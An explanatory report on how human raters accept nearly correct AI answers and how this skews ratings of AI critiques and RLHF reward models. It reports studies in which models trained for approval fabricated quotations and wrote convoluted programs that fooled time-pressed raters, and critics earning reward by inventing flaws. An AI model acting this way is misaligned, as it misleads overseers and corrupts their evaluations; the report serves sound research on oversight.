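# How human raters misjudge nearly correct AI answers, and what this does to ratings of AI critiques

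## Rating an answer and rating a critique of it

In human evaluation, people judge what a language model has written, such as whether a proof holds, a program works, or a summary matches its source. Companies and researchers use these judgements to measure and train models. In recent years they have also begun asking people to judge critiques, in which a model assesses an answer and explains what is right or wrong with it. A rater's mistake about the answer also affects their judgement of the critique. A rater who takes a wrong answer for a right one will tend to mark down a critique that exposes the error and reward one that overlooks it.

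Here, an *answer* is the model output being assessed, such as a solution, proof, program or summary. A *critique* is a written assessment of whether an answer is correct, with reasons. Researchers also call critiques feedback, explanations or rationales. A *verdict* is a judgement that an answer is correct or incorrect. Raters give verdicts, and most critiques contain one.

### Why people rate answers

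If the solution to a maths problem is a single number, a program can check a model's answer without a human judge. Proofs and summaries have no such answer key. Even a correct number doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, because a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, their report on a theorem-proving model. They had mathematical experts score proofs on a three-level scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap.

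Developers can also use scores like these to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt, people score or rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what people rated highly. This is useful because judging an answer usually takes a person less time and skill than writing an ideal one, but it depends on people judging well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give solutions that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

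People cannot read every output that a training run generates, so developers use a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the score a person would give. They fit it to human ratings and then train the main model to earn high predicted scores. The reward model can learn the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgement. One rater's random slip has little effect among thousands of ratings, but when many raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns to predict it, and training then rewards the main model for answers that benefit from it.

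### Why people rate critiques

One purpose is to find out which model is the better critic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, built a small critic model and had annotators score its feedback from 1 to 7 alongside feedback from three rival models. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, showed contractors four critiques of the same program at once, without telling them who or what had written each. They turned the contractors' preferences into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, under which a critic with rating R_A beats a critic with rating R_B with probability

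1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. On code with errors that people had already caught, contractors preferred critiques from the team's GPT-4-based critic to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Any such figure combines many individual judgements, so its reliability depends on theirs.

Researchers also use ratings to train critics. McAleese and colleagues used the same method as for answers. They sampled several critiques, had contractors rate them, fit a reward model to the ratings and trained the critic against it. Shao and colleagues had experts score a model's written analyses of proofs, then used those scores to train another model to check such analyses.

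Finally, researchers have critiques rated to test how well models explain mistakes. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) had machine learning experts score model-written explanations of why maths answers were right or wrong. They wanted to learn whether models can work out what is wrong with an answer when nobody has explained the mistake to them.

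### The verdict hidden in the rating

In principle, rating an answer and rating a critique of it are separate tasks, and Saunders and colleagues list them that way. To rate an answer, the rater sees a question and the answer and decides whether the answer contains flaws. To rate a critique, the rater also sees the critique and decides whether it is valid and helpful.

Rating a critique is not separate from rating the answer. In their scheme, a critique always points out a flaw, so if the critique is valid, the answer has a flaw. A rater who has found the answer flawless must therefore reject every critique of it, however good, or change their mind about the answer. Rating a critique logically requires judging the answer first, even if the rating form has no place to record that judgment.

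Some rating instructions explicitly tell the annotator to check a critique's verdict before weighing its reasons. On the 1–7 scale in *Shepherd*, the annotator must "first" check whether the feedback judged the answer correctly. Feedback with the wrong verdict gets 1 to 3 points and feedback with the right verdict gets 4 to 7, so a mistake at this step puts the critique in the wrong range before the annotator considers its reasons. A rating instruction in *The Critique of Critique* (2024) opens with nearly the same check. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, the judge of a critique receives an outside verdict on the proof and compares the critique with it, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the proof is correct.

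There is a serious argument that none of this should matter much, because checking a claimed error is easier than finding one. A rater who missed a bug can still confirm it once a critique points to the line. Saunders and colleagues say a key assumption of AI-assisted evaluation is that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the original task. Shao and colleagues report from their own annotation work that reviewing issues a model has raised is easier than identifying issues from scratch.

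The argument holds for critiques that name a specific, checkable error, but not for critiques that call the answer correct. A rater can test those only by going through the whole answer again. The argument also doesn't cover problems that a critique leaves out. The form used by McAleese and colleagues includes a question on whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem, which a contractor cannot answer reliably without some idea of what the problems are. The researchers worry that contractors may struggle to spot important issues that critiques miss and to check critiques that make obscure claims.

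*Shepherd* includes an example of feedback that is hard to check. The question was why elderly people have a strong body odour, and the answer blamed a compound called nonenal. The feedback "corrected" this to nonanal. Although the correction concerns a single word, an annotator has to read enough biochemistry to rate it to know that one study linked the odour to 2-nonenal, while another failed to detect 2-nonenal and found raised levels of nonanal and other compounds instead.

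### False acceptance and false rejection

A rater's verdict can be wrong in two directions. To count the mistakes, a study needs a *reference verdict*, which it treats as true. This may come from a known solution, software tests, a formal check or careful experts.

| Reference verdict | Rater's verdict: correct | Rater's verdict: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Right acceptance (rate 1 − b) | **False rejection** (rate b) |
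| Answer is incorrect | **False acceptance** (rate a) | Right rejection (rate 1 − a) |

A *false acceptance* occurs when a rater judges an incorrect answer to be correct, and its rate *a* is the share of incorrect answers that the rater accepts. A *false rejection* occurs when a rater judges a correct answer to be incorrect, and its rate *b* is the share of correct answers that the rater rejects. Each rate is calculated within one row of the table.

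The rows matter because a single accuracy figure mixes them. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 incorrect, and rejects 3 of the correct ones and accepts 10 of the incorrect ones. Then b = 3/60 = 5% and a = 10/40 = 25%, and the rater makes 13 mistakes. On a harder batch of 20 correct and 80 incorrect answers, the same two rates produce 1 + 20 = 21 mistakes, even though the rater is no more careless. The rate *a* is also different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which in the original batch is 10 out of 67, or about 15%. The sizes of *a* and *b* for real raters have to be measured, but *a* is the bigger problem for critiques because incorrect answers most need a critique.

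### The aquarium problem

A small problem illustrates the effect on critiques. One aquarium has 4 snails and another has 32. The difference is twice the total number of fish in both aquariums, and each aquarium has the same number of fish. How many fish are in each?

The difference is 32 − 4 = 28. Twice the total number of fish is 28, so the total is 28 / 2 = 14. Two aquariums share the 14 fish equally, so each has 7.

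Suppose an answer says that 32 − 4 = 28, and 28 / 2 = 14, so there are 14 fish in each aquarium. This is a *nearly correct answer*, an incorrect answer that is mostly right but has one small or well-hidden error. Both calculations are true and belong in the solution, but 14 is the number of fish in both aquariums together. The answer leaves out the last division and gives this total as the number in each. A rater who checks the arithmetic line by line will find nothing wrong, but one who puts the result back into the problem will catch the error at once, because 14 fish in each makes 28 in all, and twice 28 is 56, not 28.

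The problem comes from the 2025 study by Alazraki and colleagues; this wrong answer and the three critiques of it below are constructed.

- **Critique A:** The answer is correct. It finds the difference in snails and halves it to get the number of fish.
- **Critique B:** The answer is incorrect. There are 14 fish in total, and the solution still has to split them between the two aquariums.
- **Critique C:** The answer is incorrect. The subtraction failed, because 32 − 4 is not 28.

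B is right about both the answer and the reason. A is wrong about the answer. C has the right verdict but gives a false reason, since 32 − 4 is 28.

*Shepherd* provides a scale for scoring critiques. A critique with the wrong verdict gets 2, and one with only the right verdict gets 4. If the answer is wrong, a critique that clearly says so but misses the important error gets 5. One that also points out the error gets 6, and one that adds very actionable advice gets 7.

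| Critique | Rater who saw the error | Rater who missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A: "correct" | 2 | 4 |
| B: "incorrect", true reason | 6 or 7 | 2 |
| C: "incorrect", false reason | 5 | 2 |

When a rater believes the answer is correct, the best of the three critiques drops by four or five points and the worst gets the highest rating. The gap between B and C also disappears, because the rater sees both as false alarms and the scale gives no reason to rate one above the other.

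These scores assume that the rater sticks to the original verdict. B could lead them to reconsider, since anyone who rereads the question after reading B can see that 14 is the total. C could make them more confident in the wrong answer, because if they check its claim, they will find that the subtraction is correct. If they see only A, nothing prompts them to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues found a real case of the reversal, though the rater was GPT-4, then a leading model, rather than a person. GPT-4 scored feedback from four critics on an answer that contained an error. Only the researchers' own critic found the error, and the other three judged the answer correct. GPT-4 gave that critic a low score and the others high ones, which the researchers attributed to a gap in GPT-4's knowledge.

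Critique C is less unusual than it may look. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the evaluators rated nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) as low quality. They rated another 14.6% of all critiques as high quality even though the verdict was wrong, perhaps because the analysis was still useful or because the evaluators themselves made mistakes.

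Shao and colleagues met the same problem in training. They rewarded their proof-checking model according to how close its score for a proof, s′, came to the expert's score, s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A model can collect the full reward here by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws, as C does. To prevent this, they multiplied the reward by R_meta, a rating between 0 and 1 of whether the issues raised exist and justify the score. If the expert scores the aquarium answer 0, A has an R_score of 0 because it treats the answer as a 1. B and C both treat it as a 0, so their R_score is 1, and R_meta then keeps B's reward at 1 and cuts C's to 0. But if the expert misses the error and records a 1, A's R_score is 1, and for B and C it is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0. B's reward is then 0 however high its R_meta is.

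## What counts as a nearly correct answer

An answer is nearly correct only if one small or well-hidden error is the sole reason to fail it, as with the aquarium answer. An answer that gets the subtraction wrong, halves the wrong figure and misreads the question is just as incorrect, but it doesn't qualify because a rater has three chances to notice an error. An answer with a slip that careful experts forgive doesn't qualify either, because its reference verdict is "correct".

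A very short error can still be serious. A missing sentence may take ten seconds to add, while one wrong symbol can leave the whole argument unsupported. A verdict of only "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't distinguish between these errors, and it also omits other information, depending on the kind of answer.

### The final number and the steps behind it

The clearest case is an answer with mostly right steps but a wrong final number. Anyone with an answer key can reject it, but the label "incorrect" doesn't show how close it came. The aquarium answer is missing one division, and it gets the same verdict as a random guess.

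A correct final answer can also come from an invalid method. Someone simplifying 16/64 can strike out both sixes and get 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, which is wrong. The answer for 16/64 is correct if the task was to give the number, but incorrect if the task was to show why. A rater who checks only the number will miss the invalid step.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often language models reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning. They collected over 5,000 proofs by language models and recruited 13 judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. One part of the collection draws on 112 problems from 2025 contests that score only the final answer. The researchers kept solutions with the right final answer and had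 the judges read the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy once the proof had to be correct as well, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, even though the two models had done about equally well on final answers.

The researchers also report that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The numbers are consistent if the drop is in percentage points and 59.5% is a share of all the problems, which would put o3's final-answer accuracy a little under 90%.

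Some of o3's loss may come from skipped steps rather than false ones. The models were prompted to write out every step, and judges were instructed to assume that a model calling a step trivial did not know how to derive it, so a solution could fail without containing a false statement. Both models date from 2025, so the sizes of the drops describe those models and not current ones.

### Gaps that a reader can fill

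Proofs raise a harder question, because almost every proof leaves something out. A marking scheme in Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, shows what a repairable gap looks like. The problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots. At one point the proof has two equations,

r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0,

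and concludes that b = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, so the conclusion holds only if r₁ and r₂ differ. A solution that never mentions this has a gap. But the problem itself guarantees that the roots differ, so any reader can supply the reason, and the scheme takes off one point out of seven.

Whether such a proof is correct or only nearly correct depends on the standard. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Acceptable faults included missed edge cases, skipped steps and small computational mistakes, as long as they were easy to fix. Under those rules the polynomial proof is correct. Under a rule that every step needs a stated reason, it is incorrect, and a clear example of a nearly correct answer. Neither label shows that the proof has a gap that one sentence would close.

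### Fatal gaps that look like omissions

Other gaps look much the same on the page and cannot be filled. The *Open Proof Corpus* includes an attempt by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at an inequality about positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. The goal is to show that

(a+b)/(a+b+1) + (b+c)/(b+c+1) + (c+a)/(c+a+1) ≥ 2.

R1 correctly shows that the left-hand side is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. It also correctly shows that S is at least 3. It then concludes that the left-hand side is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2.

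That last step has the inequality sign backwards. If S is at least 3, then 3 − S/3 is at *most* 2. With a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, S is 3.5, and R1's argument shows only that the left-hand side is at least about 1.83. The original inequality is true (the left-hand side is about 2.32 for these numbers), but this argument can't prove it because R1's lower bound falls below 2. The proof needs a different opening estimate, since reversing the sign wouldn't fix it.

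A rater who checks each formula separately will find two true statements and a familiar conclusion. A rater who feels uneasy about the last line may still think it is only too brief. Ma and colleagues found this second mistake in a language model grader. They inspected 50 solutions on which at least two of the grader's five runs differed from the human score by at least two points. The grader often mistook fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction of the problem to a simpler one, for minor gaps in justification. People may not make this mistake as often, but it is easy to see why they might, since both kinds of flaw look like a claim without enough support.

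Sometimes a model cites a problem where its proof has a gap. Dekoninck and colleagues found more than 15 solutions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appealed to problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, typically where it seemed to be stuck. G8 is a geometry problem, but one of these solutions was to a problem about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. A reader who doesn't look up the reference could mistake it for an ordinary shortcut. In another example, xAI's Grok 3 Mini checked a claim about triangles on an equilateral triangle and some numerical cases, attributed the mismatches to rounding, and declared the claim true for every acute triangle.

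Models rarely indicate that they could not solve a problem. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model did so, and o3 wrote all but five of those. An answer with a stated gap is still incorrect, but this report does not count it as nearly correct, because the rater does not have to find the gap.

So a rating of "incorrect" doesn't distinguish R1's proof from one that merely leaves out a mention of distinct roots. A rating of "correct" is just as uninformative, because the rater may have missed the gap, or noticed it and taken it for an omission.

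### A program that fails on rare inputs

Suppose a program that checks for leap years answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. It is wrong for three years in every 400. A rater who tests it on this year, last year and the next leap year will find no errors.

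The verdict "incorrect" doesn't show how rare the failures are or how much harm they do. The verdict also depends on the task. The program is correct if it only has to process birth dates of living people, because nobody alive was born in 1900 or earlier, but not if it has to price a 99-year lease. When nobody has stated which years matter, two competent raters can disagree without either having missed anything.

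### What a graded scale adds

One response is to give raters more than two options. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a test of proofs at the level of advanced university courses. For this test, 48 experts scored five models' solutions to 272 problems as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, where 0.25 marks a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 an expository oversight. Two experts scored each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Each expert also marked the places where a solution went wrong.

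Gonzalez and colleagues also convert the scores to pass or fail, with 0.9 as the pass mark, which hides how much of a failed proof was right. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the five models, passed on 86.4% of problems and had an average score of 0.91. Even if every passing proof had scored a full 1, the other 13.6% would need to average about 0.34. Many of the failed proofs therefore contained a good deal of correct work.

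A grader that only marks answers correct or incorrect can miss the best one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used automated graders to pick the best proof for each problem. Human experts gave the proofs picked by a binary grader an average score of 2.48 out of 7. Proofs picked by the best grader on a 0–7 scale averaged 4.14, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The scale was not that grader's only advantage, since it also used a reference solution and a marking scheme and combined five runs. Still, a binary grader cannot rank a proof worth 7 above one worth 5 if it accepts both.

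Partial credit doesn't measure how easily an answer will fool a rater, though. R1's inequality proof might earn very little because its central step fails, but it could still fool a rater because almost every line is true. A half-finished proof that openly stops in the middle might earn more without misleading anyone.

A graded scale also requires a choice of pass mark, and nearly correct answers cluster around that mark. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared language-model judges with human graders on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The human graders used the 0–7 scale, and Grayzel set the pass mark at 6. A panel of three model judges, which passed a proof only if all three agreed, passed 45 proofs that the human graders had scored below 6. Of those 45, 32 had scored 4 or 5.

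Grayzel attributes much of this to the scale. The model judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that found a proof largely right but incomplete had to give it 1 or 6, and 6 is a pass. The pass mark also matters. Any of the 32 proofs with a grade of 5 would count as correct under the *Open Proof Corpus* rule, and the model judges would then have been right to accept it.

Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 disputed proofs, including some that the model judges had failed and the human graders had passed. Its grade matched the human grader's on 22 and the judges' on 18. Its explanations typically accepted the broad argument, and the grade depended on one technical judgment, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The sample is small and the regrades are one more model's opinion, but disagreeing about whether a proof may cite a theorem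 is different from failing to notice a reversed inequality.

### Rater error and reasonable difference

Professional mathematicians also disagree about what counts as valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially over whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, which looks more like a difference in standards than in attention. Those who rejected it were also more confident than those who accepted it.

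Such disagreement has limits. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. They also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the unusual ones.

Evaluations of a proof also depend on who the rater thinks wrote it. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated arguments that they believed came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the author's name. A step missing from a colleague's proof can seem like a courtesy to the reader, while the same gap in a student's proof raises the suspicion that the student couldn't fill it. Dekoninck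 and colleagues settled this for their judges by telling them to assume that the model could not derive a step it called trivial.

Clear rules of this kind seem to help. When two judges disagreed about a proof in the *Open Proof Corpus*, the coordinator looked for the reason. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which better instructions could not have prevented. Judges could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for less than 3% of proofs. These judges were trained and had detailed criteria, so the findings shouldn't be generalized to raters who get one line of instructions.

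### Rating indeterminacy

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study *rating indeterminacy*, which occurs when the criteria allow more than one defensible rating. This is not quite the same as disagreement between raters, since one person can consider two ratings of the same item reasonable. They attribute it to ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, and vagueness, where the instructions do not fully define the property being rated. For example, the leap-year program is ambiguous if nobody says which years it must handle, and "Is this proof complete?" is vague unless the instructions specify what a proof may assume.

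Most rating forms use *forced choice*, which means that the rater must pick exactly one option. If half the raters mark a proof "correct" and half mark it "incorrect", the tally doesn't show whether each rater is certain of their verdict or whether they all think both verdicts are defensible and picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings reveal what raters consider reasonable only if the form covers every combination of options, for example with a "Maybe" that raters are to use whenever both "Yes" and "No" fit. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, in which the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply.

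A judge in the *Open Proof Corpus* might tick the "uncertain" box because the rules permit two verdicts, or because they suspect an error and can't find it, so the box is not quite an option for nearly correct answers.

To connect the two kinds of form, Guerdan and colleagues use the probability

β = P(the response set includes the positive option | the forced choice was negative).

For verdicts on answers, β would be the chance that a rater who marked an answer "incorrect" would also have accepted "correct" as reasonable. If β is 0, no rater who chose "incorrect" would also have accepted "correct". When language models judged the fluency of summaries, their estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so a forced "no" ruled out "yes" much more often for some models than for others.

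The practical aim of that work was to choose a language model to use in place of human raters. The usual method is to pick the model whose forced-choice ratings agree best with people's. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, this method chose models that performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. That figure is a worst case and comes partly from simulation, because Guerdan and colleagues had no response sets from people for these tasks and so tried a range of values for the human β. The result shows that forced choice can mislead badly, but the tasks involved properties such as relevance, toxicity and factual consistency, not mathematical proof, and the 31% doesn't measure how many verdicts on proofs or programs are indeterminate.

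### Would the rater change the verdict?

A direct way to tell a rater's mistake from a reasonable disagreement is to show the rater exactly where the answer goes wrong and ask for the verdict again. A rater who accepted the aquarium answer will usually recognise their mistake and change the verdict when shown the missing division. A rater who accepted a proof that cites a classical theorem may agree that the theorem isn't proved and still keep the verdict. This rater didn't overlook anything. They misapplied the instructions if those required a proof of the theorem, but if the instructions didn't cover this, accepting and rejecting the proof are both defensible.

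A rater may also deny that the flaw exists. This is a factual dispute and is often easy to check, for example by substituting a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8 into R1's bound, or by running the program on the year 2100. Sometimes the check will show that the rater is right, and the reference verdict will have to change.

A weakness of the test is that people can defer to a confident claim without understanding it. A study can control for this by also showing raters invented flaws in correct answers. If raters abandon right verdicts about as readily as wrong ones, they are deferring to the claims rather than recognizing flaws. Pointing to the step without revealing the reference verdict also helps, because raters then have to judge the flaw for themselves.

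The outcome affects the rate of false acceptance. Suppose the earlier rater, who accepted 10 of 40 incorrect answers (25%), is shown the flaws, withdraws 6 of those verdicts and stands by the other 4. If the instructions allow either verdict on those 4 answers, removing them leaves 6 false acceptances among 36 answers, or about 17%. The rater should also recheck the 30 rejected answers, because some may be just as indeterminate, and removing those would raise the rate again.

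## How often raters accept wrong answers, and why

Real raters can accept far more than the 25% of wrong answers in that example. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The raters accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong answers before the models were trained to win approval, and 48% to 70% afterward. Other researchers dispute whether that training resembles normal practice, but the judgments come from real people working under known conditions.

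### Before and after training for approval

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The reference verdict came from three to five readers with no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, so a program that fails only on very rare inputs could still count as correct.

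The models had 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues taught them each task from examples and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the general one to imitate the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

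The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the set. This crude reward predicted raters' verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49), and almost as well as another rater's verdict did (0.63).

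Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had 3 minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped the weakest after a trial round, including some who agreed with every argument and some whose verdicts read like ChatGPT's. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

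For each task, the raters judged the model's pre-RLHF and post-RLHF answers to 250 questions, without knowing which version had written them. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure rater who chose 50% counted as rejecting the answer.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | All mistaken verdicts, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
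|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although RLHF barely changed how many answers were correct. On the reading questions, random guessing would accept half of the wrong answers. Raters accepted slightly fewer than half before RLHF and clearly more than half after it. They were also more often 100% confident in a wrong answer. The programming raters mostly went no higher than 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

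The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the rise. This restriction also shrinks the sample to about 100 questions in each case.

The other two columns show whether false rejection changed as well. Each false acceptance adds to both approvals and mistakes, while each false rejection lowers approvals and raises mistakes by the same amount. If the share of correct answers stays the same, changes in false rejection therefore cancel out when the two increases are added, and half the sum is the increase in mistakes due to false acceptance. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so false acceptance explains almost all of the new mistakes. For reading with the task-specific reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6. False acceptance then explains 10.8 points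 of the new mistakes and false rejection the other 4.8, so those raters also rejected more of the correct answers.

### Effort and time

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters made more mistakes because they tried less hard. The reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programming raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, against 540 seconds before RLHF, and wrote slightly more tests and more varied ones. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model, as did 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading experiments, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

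The time limits matter more. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes, so they could only search it for the relevant part. The programming raters were also close to their limit of 600 seconds. Readers without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the same reading questions well enough to supply the reference verdicts, so more time would probably have prevented at least some of these mistakes. The study didn't test this or compare raters of different skill. Its rates are best read as those of competent people in a hurry, and much commercial rating is also done in a hurry.

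### What the raters missed

Both the untrained and trained models invented evidence for wrong answers to reading questions, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The untrained model argued for the wrong answer with a loose chain of claims about publishers' costs. The trained model's argument included what looked like quotations, with named researchers and a figure of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

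The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it might start by arguing for answer A and end up arguing for B, and raters noticed. After training, it argued for the same answer throughout, and when it confused cause and effect, the error was less obvious.

When writing programs, the trained model avoided the faults that raters looked for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding 25, 50 or 100 rouble notes. The original program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were any. Raters rejected it because they expected it to crash at the front of the queue. They were right to reject it, but their reason was slightly wrong, because Python treats position −1 in a list as the last item, so the clerk would have taken change from someone at the back. The trained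 model's program included the missing check but was wrong for other reasons. It passed all five of the rater's tests, and the rater accepted it.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. In one pair, the original program passed 58.1% of the full tests, and a rater saw from its clear layout that it ignored a condition. The trained model's program passed 32.6%, but the rater couldn't follow it. The rater wrote three tests instead and accepted the program when it passed them.

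Many of these answers were too flawed to count as nearly correct, but they looked right under the checks that raters had time for. A program that fails two-thirds of its tests has more wrong with it than one small flaw, and a wrong reading answer with invented quotations contains little that is right. The table therefore doesn't show how often raters accept nearly correct answers, and that rate might be higher or lower.

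### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code. They found that during training it cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. A model can't learn to find the right answers from such passages. The reward models weren't shown the passages at all, so they couldn't check the answers and could only reward arguments for sounding good.

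They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little, so the missing text made a large difference. Even then, unlike in the original set-up, accuracy didn't fall as reward rose. They couldn't say whether this was because of the newer model or the reasoning instruction.

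The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may have encouraged dense programs. Some of the unreadable programs could therefore come from that limit rather than from any advantage in confusing raters.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as part of the design, because human judges often can't check a whole source either. That is true of some rating work, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The 2024 paper also presents its training as a standard pipeline and doesn't mention the shortened passages.

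The criticism therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces answers like these. It casts less doubt on the measurements of the raters, who had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers. With the corrected training, about 28% of the answers would still be wrong, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how many of those wrong answers a rater would accept.

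Some other evidence suggests that training for approval makes answers more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These counts of misleading language don't measure how often raters accepted wrong answers.

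### Assertive tone

The wording of an answer affects how many errors people find in it, even when the model was not trained for approval. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions about tone. Some instructions were to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others were to sound authoritative and persuasive. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs, including some written under instructions to use simple or complex language.

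Changing the tone might change the real number of errors, so the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Share of errors missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
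| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real, which is generous to them. On that assumption, they found 2.2 of every 24.6 faulty outputs in the assertive group, or 9%.

Tone affected the crowdworkers more than the facts did. Compared with ordinary outputs, they marked more factual errors in cautious outputs and fewer in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Complex language had no comparable effect.

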